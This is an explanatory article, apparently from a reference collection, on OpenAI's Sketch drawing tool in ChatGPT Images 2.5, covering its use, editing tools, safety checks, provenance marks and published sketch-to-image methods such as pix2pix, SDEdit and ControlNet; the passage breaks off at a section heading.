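# Sketch in ChatGPT Images 2.5: turning user drawings into finished images

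## What Sketch is and what came before it in ChatGPT

Sketch is a drawing tool inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The user makes a rough drawing on a canvas in the chat and adds a description, and ChatGPT turns the two into a finished picture. OpenAI released Sketch on 8 September 2026 together with ChatGPT Images 2.5, the image model that produces the pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the release announcement, suggests drawing the layout of a room, the contour of an outfit or "just a funny doodle". The company aims the tool at people who are not artists.

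OpenAI released Images 2.5 to all ChatGPT users, free and paid, and to users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for longer work tasks and for programming. It is less clear whether Sketch is available as widely. In the announcement, OpenAI tells readers only to type "@Sketch" in ChatGPT and names no device. The same day's entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* lists the tool as available on mobile, as did the company's help page, *Images in ChatGPT*, in late October. However, according to gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT Sketch turns your bad drawings into detailed AI images* (2026), a short item on a news aggregator, a tester at the technology site The Verge used a mouse to draw a cat, which suggests a computer. OpenAI documents the tool for the mobile app, so a user who cannot find Sketch in a desktop browser has probably done nothing wrong.

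OpenAI did not change its limits on image generation when it introduced Sketch. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may be able to decide whether the teenager can create images.

### Prompts, image models and reference images

An image model is a program trained on a very large number of existing pictures to produce new ones. The user describes the picture in a prompt, a written instruction such as "a watercolour of a red house surrounded by trees". The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the number of windows, the side the door is on and the direction of the light. The same prompt sent twice will usually produce two different houses.

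A reference image is a picture that the user supplies with the prompt to specify some of what the words leave open. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave an example in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, on the day of the release. He sent the new model a line chart of how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, with the prompt "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". The model returned a picture of the chart, with its title, axes and steeply climbing blue line, and in front of it a cartoon raccoon in glasses and a white lab coat, sitting at a desk with a mug and a stack of books. The model took the chart from the reference image and the raccoon from the prompt, and added the glasses, mug and books, which Willison hadn't requested.

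A drawing made in Sketch is also a reference image, but unlike Willison's chart, it isn't meant to stay on the page. A person who draws a wobbly rectangle for a sofa wants a sofa in its place, at about the same size and in the same corner of the room. Such a drawing mostly shows positions, proportions and outlines, which are tedious to put into words. For example, a sofa that fills the lower left third of the picture, turned slightly towards a window whose sill is level with the sofa's back, takes a few seconds to draw but a long sentence to describe.

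### Using a drawing in ChatGPT before Sketch

People could give ChatGPT drawings long before September 2026, but over the years there were changes in how much of a drawing was kept in the finished picture.

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI added two features to ChatGPT. Users could upload pictures and ask about them, and they could request new pictures from DALL-E 3, the company's image model at the time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, the upload feature lets the chatbot "understand and interpret" a picture, which means that it can answer questions about what the picture shows. DALL-E 3, as ChatGPT used it, accepted only text. When a user uploaded a drawing and asked for a finished version, ChatGPT's language model wrote a description of the drawing, and DALL-E 3 made a picture from that description without receiving the drawing itself.

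The weak point of this route was the text description, which could not easily record exact shapes, sizes and positions. For a drawing of a house at the far left of the page, with a crooked chimney and a path that bends twice on its way to the door, a good description would include the chimney and the path, and perhaps the position of the house. It would probably leave out the exact curve of the path, the height of the chimney relative to the roof and the amount of empty page on the right. DALL-E had to fill in whatever was missing, so the result could easily contain all the right objects in the wrong places.

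In March 2025, OpenAI released image generation in GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and users no longer had to describe their drawings in words. According to the *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, the model could edit pictures based on image inputs and use reference images. A user could now draw on paper, upload a photo of the page and ask for a finished version, and the model could work from the drawing itself.

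OpenAI opened the GPT-4o technology to developers as gpt-image-1 in April 2025 and followed it with gpt-image-1.5 in December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. The December release also added an area for images inside ChatGPT. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), OpenAI promised precise edits to photographs and generation up to four times as fast. Images 2.0, the direct predecessor of the model that arrived with Sketch, followed on 21 April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes its main new feature as a "thinking mode", in which the system can search the web and reason about a request before it makes the picture.

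Throughout this period, users still had to make their drawings outside ChatGPT, on paper, in a tablet app or in a paint program. OpenAI likewise suggested that users who wanted the chatbot to focus on one part of a picture mark that part in a photo editor before uploading the picture.

### What Sketch added

Sketch put the canvas inside the chat. The user can draw, pick a colour, erase and undo, then write a prompt and send it with the drawing, without needing a camera or a second program. This matters because few people will open a drawing program, save a file and upload it for a task as small as showing roughly where a sofa goes.

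For about a year and a half before Sketch, ChatGPT could already work from drawings well enough to be useful. OpenAI still tells users that they can upload an existing image and describe the changes they want, so they can upload a careful pencil drawing or a design from a tablet.

It is harder to tell whether Images 2.5 handles drawings better than its predecessors did. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, lists "sketch-based generation" among the new features, alongside product conveniences such as templates and shared prompts. It describes the training data only broadly, as material from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, and does not mention special training on rough drawings. OpenAI's announcement says the model is better at preserving the subjects of reference images, but that claim is about photographs. Keeping a face recognisable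 from one photograph to the next is a different task from turning a few pencil strokes into a plausible cat, and a model can improve at one without improving at the other.

Some of the general improvements should still help people who start from a sketch. OpenAI reports that the model changes only what the user asks it to change and better preserves earlier edits as a conversation goes on. The first picture from a rough drawing is seldom quite right. If the model put the sofa in the correct corner but made it green, the user can ask for a blue one with less risk of losing the layout.

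### The rest of the September release

Sketch was one of several additions that day. Templates give users a starting point for common formats such as posters and merchandise, and ChatGPT may ask follow-up questions to fill in the details. Comments let users place a remark directly on the part of a picture that needs changing. Prompt sharing lets users include the prompt when they share a picture, so that others can try the idea with their own photographs. OpenAI's example was a 1980s-style portrait.

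OpenAI also cut the waiting time by up to 50% compared with Images 2.0, but its help page still warned in October that a picture might take a few minutes. OpenAI gave some users a game of Snake to play while they waited.

Developers can use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) in two versions. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare is the default for most applications, and OpenAI says it makes better pictures than GPT-Image-2, the previous developer model, at 50% lower latency. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst takes longer but offers tighter control over edits, for work such as advertising campaigns and polished product pictures. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises developers who were satisfied with GPT-Image-2 to try Flare and check that the quality holds. For tasks that were too hard for GPT-Image-2, it recommends starting with Sunburst, then running the same prompts and inputs through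 Flare to see whether the faster version is good enough. OpenAI does not say in its announcement which version, if either, ChatGPT uses for Sketch.

OpenAI's announcement opens by saying that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image tools, or roughly 5,000 every second. News items about the release often repeat this figure. It covers everything made in ChatGPT Images and through the API, and most of those images have nothing to do with drawing. OpenAI published the figure on the day Sketch came out, so it reflects use before the tool was available and doesn't show how many people draw in ChatGPT.

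### Images 2.6

Images 2.5 was OpenAI's newest image model for eight weeks, until the company released Images 2.6 in ChatGPT, Codex and the API on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) lists the main changes as faster generation, more precise editing, new controls for developers and GIF creation. The two developer versions are still called Flare and Sunburst, and Flare can produce a picture in as little as six seconds at its low quality setting.

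OpenAI says the model is 50% faster, which could mean two things. If it works at 1.5 times its former rate, a picture that took 30 seconds now takes 20. If the waiting time has halved, the same picture takes 15 seconds.

In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life*, Graham Barlow tried the new version on a photograph of his cat and found it a modest update with only two new features. These were the GIFs and a persistent reference image, which the user uploads once and can then use throughout a long series of edits. Barlow thought the reference image might prove more useful in the long run. It should suit people who draw on paper and upload their drawings, because they would no longer need to upload the same drawing for each variation.

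By then the weekly total had risen to 4 billion images, a third more than in September. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI described the scope slightly differently this time, as ChatGPT, Codex and the API. It again gave no separate number for Sketch. By late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also listed a system card for 2.6, which covers the model's capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and the marks that identify its images as AI-made.

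Neither OpenAI's summary of the changes nor Barlow's count of new features mentions Sketch, so the tool most likely works as it did in September, with the newer model now producing the picture. The help page from late October does not settle this, because it predates 2.6 by about a week. Reviews from September show what Sketch did with Images 2.5, but the same drawing may come out differently today.

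## From drawing to finished picture, step by step

Suppose someone wants to see how a small living room would look rearranged, with the sofa under the window, an armchair in the opposite corner and a low round table between them. With Sketch, they open a canvas, draw the room, confirm the drawing, complete a prompt and send it with the drawing to ChatGPT. The first picture will probably need a correction or two, and ChatGPT has separate tools for that.

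### Opening the canvas

In the mobile app, the user types @ in the message box and selects Sketch. This is the only route on OpenAI's help page. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*, Graham Barlow, who tested the release for a day, tells readers to choose Images from ChatGPT's main menu and then Sketch, at the top of the options.

Accounts also differ on which devices Sketch works on. OpenAI promises the image model on "desktop, mobile, and web" but documents Sketch only for the mobile app. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026) describes drawing with a finger on a touchscreen. But Barlow mentions a finger or a mouse, and the Verge tester in the gen-ai.news item drew with a mouse.

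OpenAI's release notes introduce the instructions for Sketch with the words "On mobile", but this may not rule out other devices. The same entry uses those words for editing and commenting on a finished picture, yet Barlow describes the editing toolbar, including comments, in the web version as well. Two reviewers also mention a mouse, so Sketch probably worked on computers for at least some people at launch.

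OpenAI's later notes don't settle the matter. Between 9 September and late October, the company changed one verb in the help page's steps, from "tap" the checkmark to "select" it. "Select" also suits a mouse, but the change is far too little evidence to support a conclusion. The release notes up to 30 October contain no further entry on Sketch, and neither do the entries for 10 to 13 November in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its combined release notes.

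A person at a computer can try both routes in a few seconds and, if neither works, draw on a phone instead. ChatGPT saves every finished picture under Images, which is also available on the web, so the user can draw the room on a phone and correct the picture on a larger screen.

### Drawing the room

The canvas is basic. Barlow compared it to Microsoft's old drawing program, "MS Paint from 1995", but thought it good enough for a quick sketch. OpenAI lists colours, an eraser and undo. Neither OpenAI nor Barlow mentions a choice of brushes or line widths, a fill tool, ready-made shapes, layers or a text tool. Some of these may exist, but it is safer to plan a drawing that doesn't need them.

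Undo removes the whole of the last stroke, such as a wall drawn at the wrong angle, while the eraser can remove part of a line, such as the section of a table's outline that runs across the sofa. It is best to fix mistakes before confirming the drawing, which is when OpenAI says to use these tools, because it doesn't explain how to reopen the canvas afterwards.

Before drawing, the user has to choose a point of view. A room layout can be a floor plan or a view from the doorway. The plan is easier to draw, since the sofa is a long rectangle and the table a circle. But if the user wants something like a photograph, the model has to infer from the plan what would be visible at eye level, how large each piece of furniture would look and which pieces would block others. A view from the doorway is harder to draw, but it puts the sofa roughly where it should appear in the picture, so it is probably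 the safer choice when the finished picture should show a particular arrangement.

A blue rectangle on the wall may be easier to recognise as a window than a black one, which could equally be a painting or a television. But the model could also take the colour as an instruction and produce a blue window frame. Someone who uses colours only to tell objects apart can say so in the prompt.

### Confirming the drawing and completing the prompt

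When the drawing is ready, the user selects the checkmark, which Barlow describes as a blue tick. ChatGPT then fills in a prompt to convert the sketch into a full image, and the user can add details. OpenAI doesn't mention this prefilled prompt in its instructions and asks the user to write instructions describing the image. The accounts are compatible because the user ends up with an editable prompt either way.

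As Barlow describes it, the ready-made prompt only covers what to do with the drawing. It doesn't identify the long rectangle as a sofa, and it leaves the materials, light and style for the model to choose. Sending it unchanged may be fine for a doodle, where a surprise is part of the fun. For a room the user wants to furnish, adding these details to the prompt makes the picture useful.

OpenAI recommends including the subject, colours or style in the prompt. In its April 2026 guide, *Creating images with ChatGPT*, it says that one to three clear sentences are usually enough, and that they should cover what the image is, how it should feel and what it is for. For the living room, the first sentence could ask for a realistic photograph taken from the doorway on a bright winter morning. The second could identify the long shape under the window as a dark green sofa and the circle as an oak table.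 The third could ask for a calm, lived-in feel and explain that the picture will help a family decide whether to move the furniture.

In *Forget 100-word prompts*, an October how-to for Tom's Guide, David Crookes suggests drawing a rough outline to set the scene and refining the details afterwards. In a sketch of a room, for example, the window's position is worth getting right at the start because it affects the light in the whole room, but the user can add the rug's pattern later.

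A phone screen is tall and narrow, but a living room usually looks better in a wide picture. ChatGPT can produce images in any aspect ratio (width to height) if the user chooses one from a picker or names it in the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether a picture made with Sketch otherwise keeps the proportions of the canvas, so it's safer to ask for a wide picture if you want one.

### Waiting for the picture

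Once the user sends the message, ChatGPT generates the picture, and the user can keep chatting in the meantime.

ChatGPT may also show short notes on its reasoning while it works. In Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), a reporter uploaded a photo of a cat and saw a note about preserving its "wonderfully unimpressed expression". If similar notes appear for a drawing, they could help the user catch mistakes before the picture is finished. For example, a note about a bed under the window would show that the model had misread the sofa.

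To remove a single image from their collection, users have to delete the conversation in which they created it, so someone trying several unrelated drawings may prefer to start a new chat for each.

### Correcting the result

The simplest way to correct the picture is to describe the change in the conversation, for instance by asking for a darker floor. This works well for changes to the whole room, but less well for a change to one of four similar cushions.

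For smaller corrections, ChatGPT has an Edit mode. On the web, the user clicks an Edit button that appears over the picture, and in the app it is enough to tap the picture. According to TechRadar, OpenAI had been rolling out the toolbar since August without formally announcing it, so it is slightly older than Sketch. Barlow lists five tools, which the user could apply to the living room as follows:

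| Tool | How it works | Possible use in the living room |
|---|---|---|
| Markup | The user adds visual elements to the picture | Showing where a floor lamp should go |
| Comment | The user clicks an object and types an instruction, which ChatGPT carries out after the user taps Send | Making one cushion blue |
| Erase | The user brushes over an object, and ChatGPT removes it | Taking out a chair that was not in the drawing |
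| Remove BG | ChatGPT keeps the foreground and makes the background transparent | Cutting out the sofa for use in another document |
| Resize | The user picks another aspect ratio, such as 3:4, 4:3 or 16:9 | Turning a tall picture into a wide one |

In ChatGPT, a comment such as "change this to blue" is an instruction to the model, whereas in most programs a comment is a note for another person. To remove a chair with Erase, the user only has to cover enough of it to make clear what should go. ChatGPT also has to fill in whatever the chair was hiding, such as part of the wall and floor.

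OpenAI's help page lists somewhat different controls: Select, Aspect ratio, Undo, Redo, Cancel and Save, plus Resize and Remove on phones. With Select, the user highlights an area and then describes the change. On a phone, a slider adjusts the size of the selection tool. It isn't clear why the two lists differ. OpenAI may have been showing different versions of the toolbar to different people, so some users may find that a button is missing or has another name.

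OpenAI warns that highlights are not always precise and that an edit may extend beyond the selected area. If the user highlights a rug and asks for a striped one, the floorboards around it may change too. OpenAI advises users who want to confine an edit to one area to name that area in the prompt, and wording such as "only the rug" may help.

ChatGPT saves each edit as a separate file, so a failed correction doesn't erase the earlier versions. Barlow could scroll through them in Edit mode and return to any of them. But if the model has put the sofa against the wrong wall and the table in the wrong place, redrawing the room may be quicker than moving everything with edits.

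### Sketching a new picture or adding to an existing one

News reports use the word "sketch" for two features. Sketch itself starts a new picture from a drawing. Axios also describes editing tools that let people add text to an existing picture or sketch an object they want to add to it.

A user who wants a floor lamp in the finished living room picture can draw a rough one beside the armchair and ask ChatGPT to add it. If the user opens Sketch instead and draws only the lamp, ChatGPT will most likely return a new picture of a lamp, without the room. Axios doesn't name the tool for adding objects. Markup seems most likely, because Barlow describes it as a way to add elements to an image, but he doesn't say whether he used it to draw an object.

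People can also draw on a picture to point at something. The Axios reporter uploaded a photo of a friend's arm tattoo and described what the friend wanted around it. ChatGPT returned four designs, each superimposed on the arm. The friend asked for some parts to be lighter and circled the spot where she wanted a particular change. Her circle only marked a location, but a circle in a Sketch drawing of the living room could well be the table. Since the same line can be an object or a pointer, a few words saying which it is are useful.

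### What OpenAI checks before showing a picture

An image request has to pass several checks, which OpenAI describes in the system card for Images 2.5. The company was particularly concerned that the model's greater realism could make deepfakes (fabricated images of real people, places or events) more convincing.

The first check happens before the request reaches the image model. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies, and ChatGPT refuses any request that breaks them.

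If the request gets through, a second model examines the image generator's input. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and has trained it to assess the content and intent of a request. It checks all text and images, so it should check a drawing from Sketch too. OpenAI says it also analyses images and prompts together. This matters because a drawing can be harmless until the user adds words. A stick figure lying on the ground could be someone asleep on a beach, but it becomes the layout for a deepfake if the prompt asks for a realistic news photograph of a named politician after a shooting.

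In the last of the three checks, the safety model examines the finished picture, and ChatGPT doesn't show it if it breaks the rules. This may be the most important check for drawings, because a few crude lines can be hard for a person or a program to interpret, while the finished picture shows in detail how the model interpreted them.

OpenAI applies an additional policy on biological risks to all inputs and outputs. To test whether the image model could give dangerous help, the company took questions from its language model tests, had the image model write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and graded the answer. Neither version of the model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological or cyber risk, but the company applied the biological safeguards for that level as a precaution. It also uses automated systems and human reviewers to check conversations for signs of biological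 misuse, and can suspend accounts.

### How often unsafe pictures got through

OpenAI tested these safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, in categories such as violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. An automated system sorted the results into three groups: the model produced a safe picture despite the prompt, the safeguards blocked the request or picture, or an unsafe picture got through.

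| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst (2.5) | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Flare (2.5) | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Out of 1,000 such prompts, about 11 would produce an unsafe picture with Sunburst, 14 with Flare and 16 with Images 2.0. Ordinary users would see far fewer, because most aren't trying to break the rules. OpenAI notes that the figures don't show how often such prompts occur in real use.

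The new versions look slightly safer than Images 2.0, but the differences in unsafe pictures are not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only those where one system succeeded and the other failed. Unsafe pictures were rare with all three models, so there can't have been many such prompts. OpenAI compared each new version with Images 2.0 but reported no test of Sunburst against Flare.

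The differences in the other two columns were significant. Both new versions produced safe pictures more often than Images 2.0 and had fewer requests blocked. So the evidence that Images 2.5 more often turns a risky prompt into an acceptable picture is stronger than the evidence that it lets fewer unsafe pictures through.

The results for individual categories need even more caution. In the extremism category, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new versions. But all the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of just 39 prompts, which would mean the improvement was a single picture. In the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the share rose from 2.45% to 2.86% with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare, and OpenAI found no significant difference there either. The company also warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

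OpenAI does not report separate safety results for drawings. The closest category combines image-based requests with religious figures, compromising depictions of real people and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's rules. In that category, unsafe pictures got through in 1.64% of cases with Sunburst, 1.53% with Flare and 2.08% with Images 2.0. The results don't show how many requests contained an image or a rough drawing, so they can't establish whether people can get a forbidden picture more easily by drawing it than by describing it.

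### The marks in the finished picture

OpenAI adds two provenance marks to its pictures, which help others identify them as made with AI. Neither is visible in the picture itself.

The first is C2PA metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that maintains a standard for recording where a file came from. The record is stored in the image file, separate from the picture, like the date and camera model in a digital photograph. Programs that support the standard can use the record to show viewers that an AI tool made the image.

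Metadata is easy to lose, even by accident. If the user sends a friend a screenshot of the living room picture, the screenshot is a new file without the original metadata. Some websites also remove metadata from uploaded pictures.

For this reason, OpenAI also uses SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. SynthID makes small changes to the picture itself that people can't see but a suitable detector can find. The watermark can therefore survive a screenshot that loses the metadata, though heavy editing may still damage it. The friend who receives the screenshot would need access to a detector to find it. The watermark is harder to remove than the metadata, but the metadata can hold more information. OpenAI adds the watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

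OpenAI acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance". Either mark is good evidence that a picture was made with AI. If a check finds neither, the picture could still have come from ChatGPT and lost its marks, or from another AI tool that doesn't add them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the metadata records that a picture began as a drawing, so the marks may not show whether the user drew the room or only described it.

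## How an image model can use a drawing

OpenAI tells users how to send a drawing to ChatGPT, but it has not explained how Images 2.5 turns the drawing into a picture. Its clearest technical description of any of its image models dates from March 2025, a year and a half before Sketch. University researchers and the makers of open models have published much more about their methods. These methods all make the picture depend on the drawing, which researchers call conditioning, but they handle badly drawn lines very differently.

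### What OpenAI has disclosed

Most image models work in one of two ways. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps until a picture remains. An autoregressive model makes its output piece by piece, basing each piece on those before it, as most chatbots do with text.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company's older image generator, DALL-E, "operates as a diffusion model", whereas the newer image generation in GPT-4o is "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". OpenAI attributed several new abilities to this difference, including the use of pictures as input.

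GPT-4o already used a single neural network to process all its inputs and outputs, whether text, audio or images, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). An uploaded drawing and the prompt can therefore influence the result together.

OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) adds that the company trained the model on online images and text together, so it learned how pictures relate to each other as well as to language. In one demonstration, a user supplied reference images and asked for a design for a vehicle with triangular wheels, labelled like a patent drawing, then asked for a photograph of the same vehicle in New York. OpenAI calls this in-context learning, meaning the model picks up details from pictures uploaded during the conversation, without further training.

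The page also contains a possible hint about the model's design. A generated photograph shows a woman at a whiteboard with "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels" written on it. Read literally, this describes a hybrid in which an autoregressive model plans the picture and a diffusion model renders it. People who knew the design may have included the diagram as a hint, but it isn't a specification, because it was part of the prompt for a picture meant to demonstrate legible handwriting.

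*Image generation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, provides firmer evidence. It describes models before GPT-Image-2 as beginning by producing "specialized image tokens". A token is a small unit of data that a model processes. In text it is often a word or part of a word, and in a picture it usually stands for a small patch.

The guide lists how many tokens these older models need for a square picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels: 272 at low quality, 1,056 at medium and 4,160 at high. OpenAI doesn't explain the numbers, but they equal 16 rows of 17 tokens, 32 rows of 33 and 64 rows of 65, each of which is a square grid with one extra token per row. The counts for tall and wide pictures fit the same pattern. At high quality, for example, a tall picture takes 6,240 tokens, which is 96 rows of 65. One would expect an extra token marking the end of each row if the model produced the picture row by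 row, like lines of text. At high quality, each remaining token would cover a patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

This describes the 2025 model, and any of it may be out of date for Sketch. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that when OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, it described the model only as a "generalist model" or "GPT for images" and declined to say whether it was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that Boyuan Chen, OpenAI's research lead for the model, said the architecture had been "revamped from scratch".

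OpenAI hasn't published a description of Images 2.5 comparable to the 2025 one. In the system card, it doesn't say what kind of model Images 2.5 is, and in the prompting guide for developers, it says only that Flare is the "small model" and Sunburst the "base model". OpenAI still charges by the token, at $8 per million for image input and $30 per million for image output. These prices don't reveal the design, because a diffusion model can also process pictures as tokens.

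In Images 2.6, developers can now set the "complexity" of a request, which controls how much the model plans before rendering, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*. A separate quality setting controls fine detail, such as texture and small lettering. These settings suggest that planning and rendering are at least partly separate stages, but they don't show what does the planning or whether the rendering is autoregressive.

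OpenAI hasn't said whether Images 2.5 is an autoregressive model, a diffusion model or a mixture of the two. It also hasn't said how the model encodes a drawing, whether ChatGPT cleans up the lines first, or whether Sketch processes drawings differently from other uploaded pictures. Published methods show how it might work.

### pix2pix: learning from pairs

This section compares the methods using one doodle of a cat, drawn in black lines on white. The cat sits on the left side of the page, with a circle for a head and an oval for a body. Its right ear is a neat triangle. Its left ear is twice as big and bends outwards because the user's finger slipped.

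The most direct approach is to train a network on many drawings paired with the pictures they should become. Isola, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2016) did this with pix2pix, a method they introduced in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. Since nobody had tens of thousands of matching drawings and photographs, they used an edge-detection program to extract outlines from about 50,000 photographs of shoes and 137,000 of handbags, and used these in place of drawings. The programmer Christopher Hesse later trained a version on about 2,000 cat photographs in the same way.

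Training involves two networks. The generator, G, receives an outline and produces a picture. The discriminator, D, receives the outline with either the real photograph or the generator's picture, and estimates the probability that the picture is real. Isola and colleagues trained the two against each other with this objective:

min over G, max over D:  E[log D(d, y)] + E[log(1 − D(d, G(d, z)))] + λ E[‖y − G(d, z)‖₁]

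Here d is the drawing, y is the real photograph paired with it, z is random noise, and E is the average over the training examples. The first two terms are the adversarial loss. Their sum is high when the discriminator gives real photographs a probability near 1 and generated pictures a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this sum and the generator to lower it, so the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

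The last term adds up the differences between the generated picture and the real photograph, pixel by pixel. The researchers set its weight, λ, to 100.

Each part of the objective makes up for a weakness in the other. Training with the pixel difference alone produces blurred pictures. An outline of a cat doesn't show whether the fur is black, white or ginger, and a dull colour in between often gives the smallest average error. The discriminator can easily identify the blurred result as fake, so the adversarial loss pushes the generator towards fur of a definite colour. But a convincing cat could still differ from the photograph in many ways, and the pixel difference keeps the output close to it.

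The researchers measured the benefit on street scenes generated from maps of where the road, cars and buildings should be. A separate program then identified what each pixel of the finished picture showed. It was right for 42% of pixels when the image model was trained with the pixel difference alone, 57% with the adversarial loss alone and 66% with both. On real photographs, it was right for 80%.

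If the user gave the doodle to a pix2pix model trained on cats, the ear would most likely stay bent and oversized, with fur filling the triangle right up to the drawn edge. A program had traced every line in the training data from a photograph, so each line marked a real edge in the right place and the network had no examples of mistaken lines. The generator also has shortcuts between its early and late layers, which carry the position of each line almost directly to the output.

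Isola and colleagues found that pix2pix models trained on traced edges could also handle some human drawings. But a cat whose head is a perfect circle is unlike any traced photograph, and the result can be a strange animal with realistic fur. The user couldn't explain what the drawing was meant to show, because pix2pix takes no written prompt. Running the same doodle again would give nearly the same cat, because the researchers found that outputs varied little despite the noise z, which was meant to provide variety.

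### SDEdit: starting from a noisy drawing

Meng, He, Song and colleagues (2021) found a way to use a drawing without any pairs. Their method, described in *SDEdit*, works with an ordinary diffusion model that has only learned to make pictures from noise. Instead of starting with pure noise, SDEdit starts partway through the process, with a noisy copy of the drawing:

x(t₀) = α(t₀) d + σ(t₀) z

In this formula, d is the drawing and z is random noise. The number σ sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the drawing remains (in one version of the method it is always 1). Both depend on the starting point t₀, which runs from 0, where the drawing is untouched, to 1, where noise hides it. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, as it does when making any other picture. It has learned what photographs look like, so it turns whatever is still visible of the drawing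 into a plausible photograph.

The choice of t₀ is a trade-off between realism and closeness to the drawing. With little noise, the result stays close to the drawing and may still look like one, while a lot of noise makes it look like a photograph that may have little to do with the drawing. Meng and colleagues got good results with values between about 0.3 and 0.6. They also proved that the distance between the drawing and the result has an upper limit, which grows with the amount of noise. In their comparisons with earlier methods based on adversarial training, people judged SDEdit's pictures more realistic in up to 98% of cases.

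These results are mostly about rough paintings with patches of colour. Line drawings are harder because noise hides a thin line sooner than a large area, where more of the noise cancels out across neighbouring pixels. Averaging over n pixels reduces random noise by a factor of √n. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels therefore reduces the noise a hundredfold, while a line 2 pixels wide and 50 long reduces it only tenfold.

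The largest area in the cat doodle is the white paper. As the noise increases, the outline fades before the whiteness does, so the user could get a pale cat on a pale background, or no cat unless the prompt asks for one. Colouring the cat in would help, because a solid orange shape would stay visible under noise that completely hides the whiskers.

Whether the model corrects the bent ear depends on t₀. At 0.3, it may keep both the bent ear and the look of the marker pen. At 0.7, it may well give the cat two normal ears, but it may also turn the head or move the cat towards the middle. The user can't keep the position and correct only the ear, because the same noise covers both. Many programs let users adjust this trade-off with a slider, which can take several tries to set.

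### ControlNet and T2I-Adapter: a separate reader for the drawing

By 2023, diffusion models could make detailed pictures from text, but retraining one to follow outlines could damage what it had already learned. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet to reduce this risk. ControlNet leaves the original model, Stable Diffusion, unchanged and trains a copy of about half of it. The copy takes the drawing as input and adds its outputs to those of the original at 13 points in the network.

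For one block of the network, the calculation looks like this:

output = F(h; Θ) + Z₂(F(h + Z₁(d); Θ′))

F is the block, and h is the unfinished picture that enters it. Θ is the original settings, which stay fixed, and Θ′ is the copy's settings, which can change. The drawing d enters the copy through a small layer, Z₁, and the copy's output returns to the main model through another small layer, Z₂.

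The researchers set both layers to zero at the beginning. Z₂ therefore multiplies the copy's output by zero at first, so the formula reduces to F(h; Θ) and the model makes exactly the same pictures as before. A layer with random settings would feed noise into a model that already works.

A layer that starts at zero can still learn. Suppose the layer calculates w × a + b, where a is its input and both w and b are zero. The output is zero, but a small change to w changes the output in proportion to a, so training can adjust w as long as a is not zero. After the first step w is no longer zero, and the rest of the copy can begin to learn as well.

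ControlNet handles imperfect drawings better than pix2pix partly because of its training data. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala again extracted lines from photographs, but for the scribble version they damaged the lines, for example by deleting parts and randomly changing their thickness. This gave them about 500,000 scribbles with matching pictures and captions. They also left out the prompt half of the time during training, so the model had to learn to recognise objects from the lines alone. As a result, it can often recognise the doodle as a cat without a prompt.

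Twelve people ranked ControlNet's results for 20 hand-drawn sketches against those of four alternatives, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet came first for both picture quality, with an average of 4.22, and fidelity to the sketch, with 4.28. One of the alternatives, a lighter version of ControlNet, was close behind.

With ControlNet, the cat would almost certainly stay on the left of the page, with its head and body where the user drew them. The ear would probably stay large and bent but have a more natural contour, because the model has learned from damaged scribbles that the true edge may be slightly to one side of the line. The model could also render the shape as a folded ear, which some cats have.

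The user can weaken the drawing's influence by multiplying the second part of the formula by a number below 1. The model can then correct the ear more freely, but it also follows every other line less closely, which is a milder form of the trade-off in SDEdit. A prompt for "a cat with two upright ears" would conflict with the drawing, and the image could follow either one.

In *T2I-Adapter*, Mou, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network with about 77 million adjustable numbers, a small fraction of Stable Diffusion's total, instead of copying half the model. The network extracts information from the drawing at four levels of detail and adds it to the original model, which again stays fixed. It runs only once per picture, while ControlNet's copy runs at every noise-removal step. Both methods should handle the bent ear in much the same way, because each has a dedicated channel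 for giving the model the positions of the lines.

### The drawing as context

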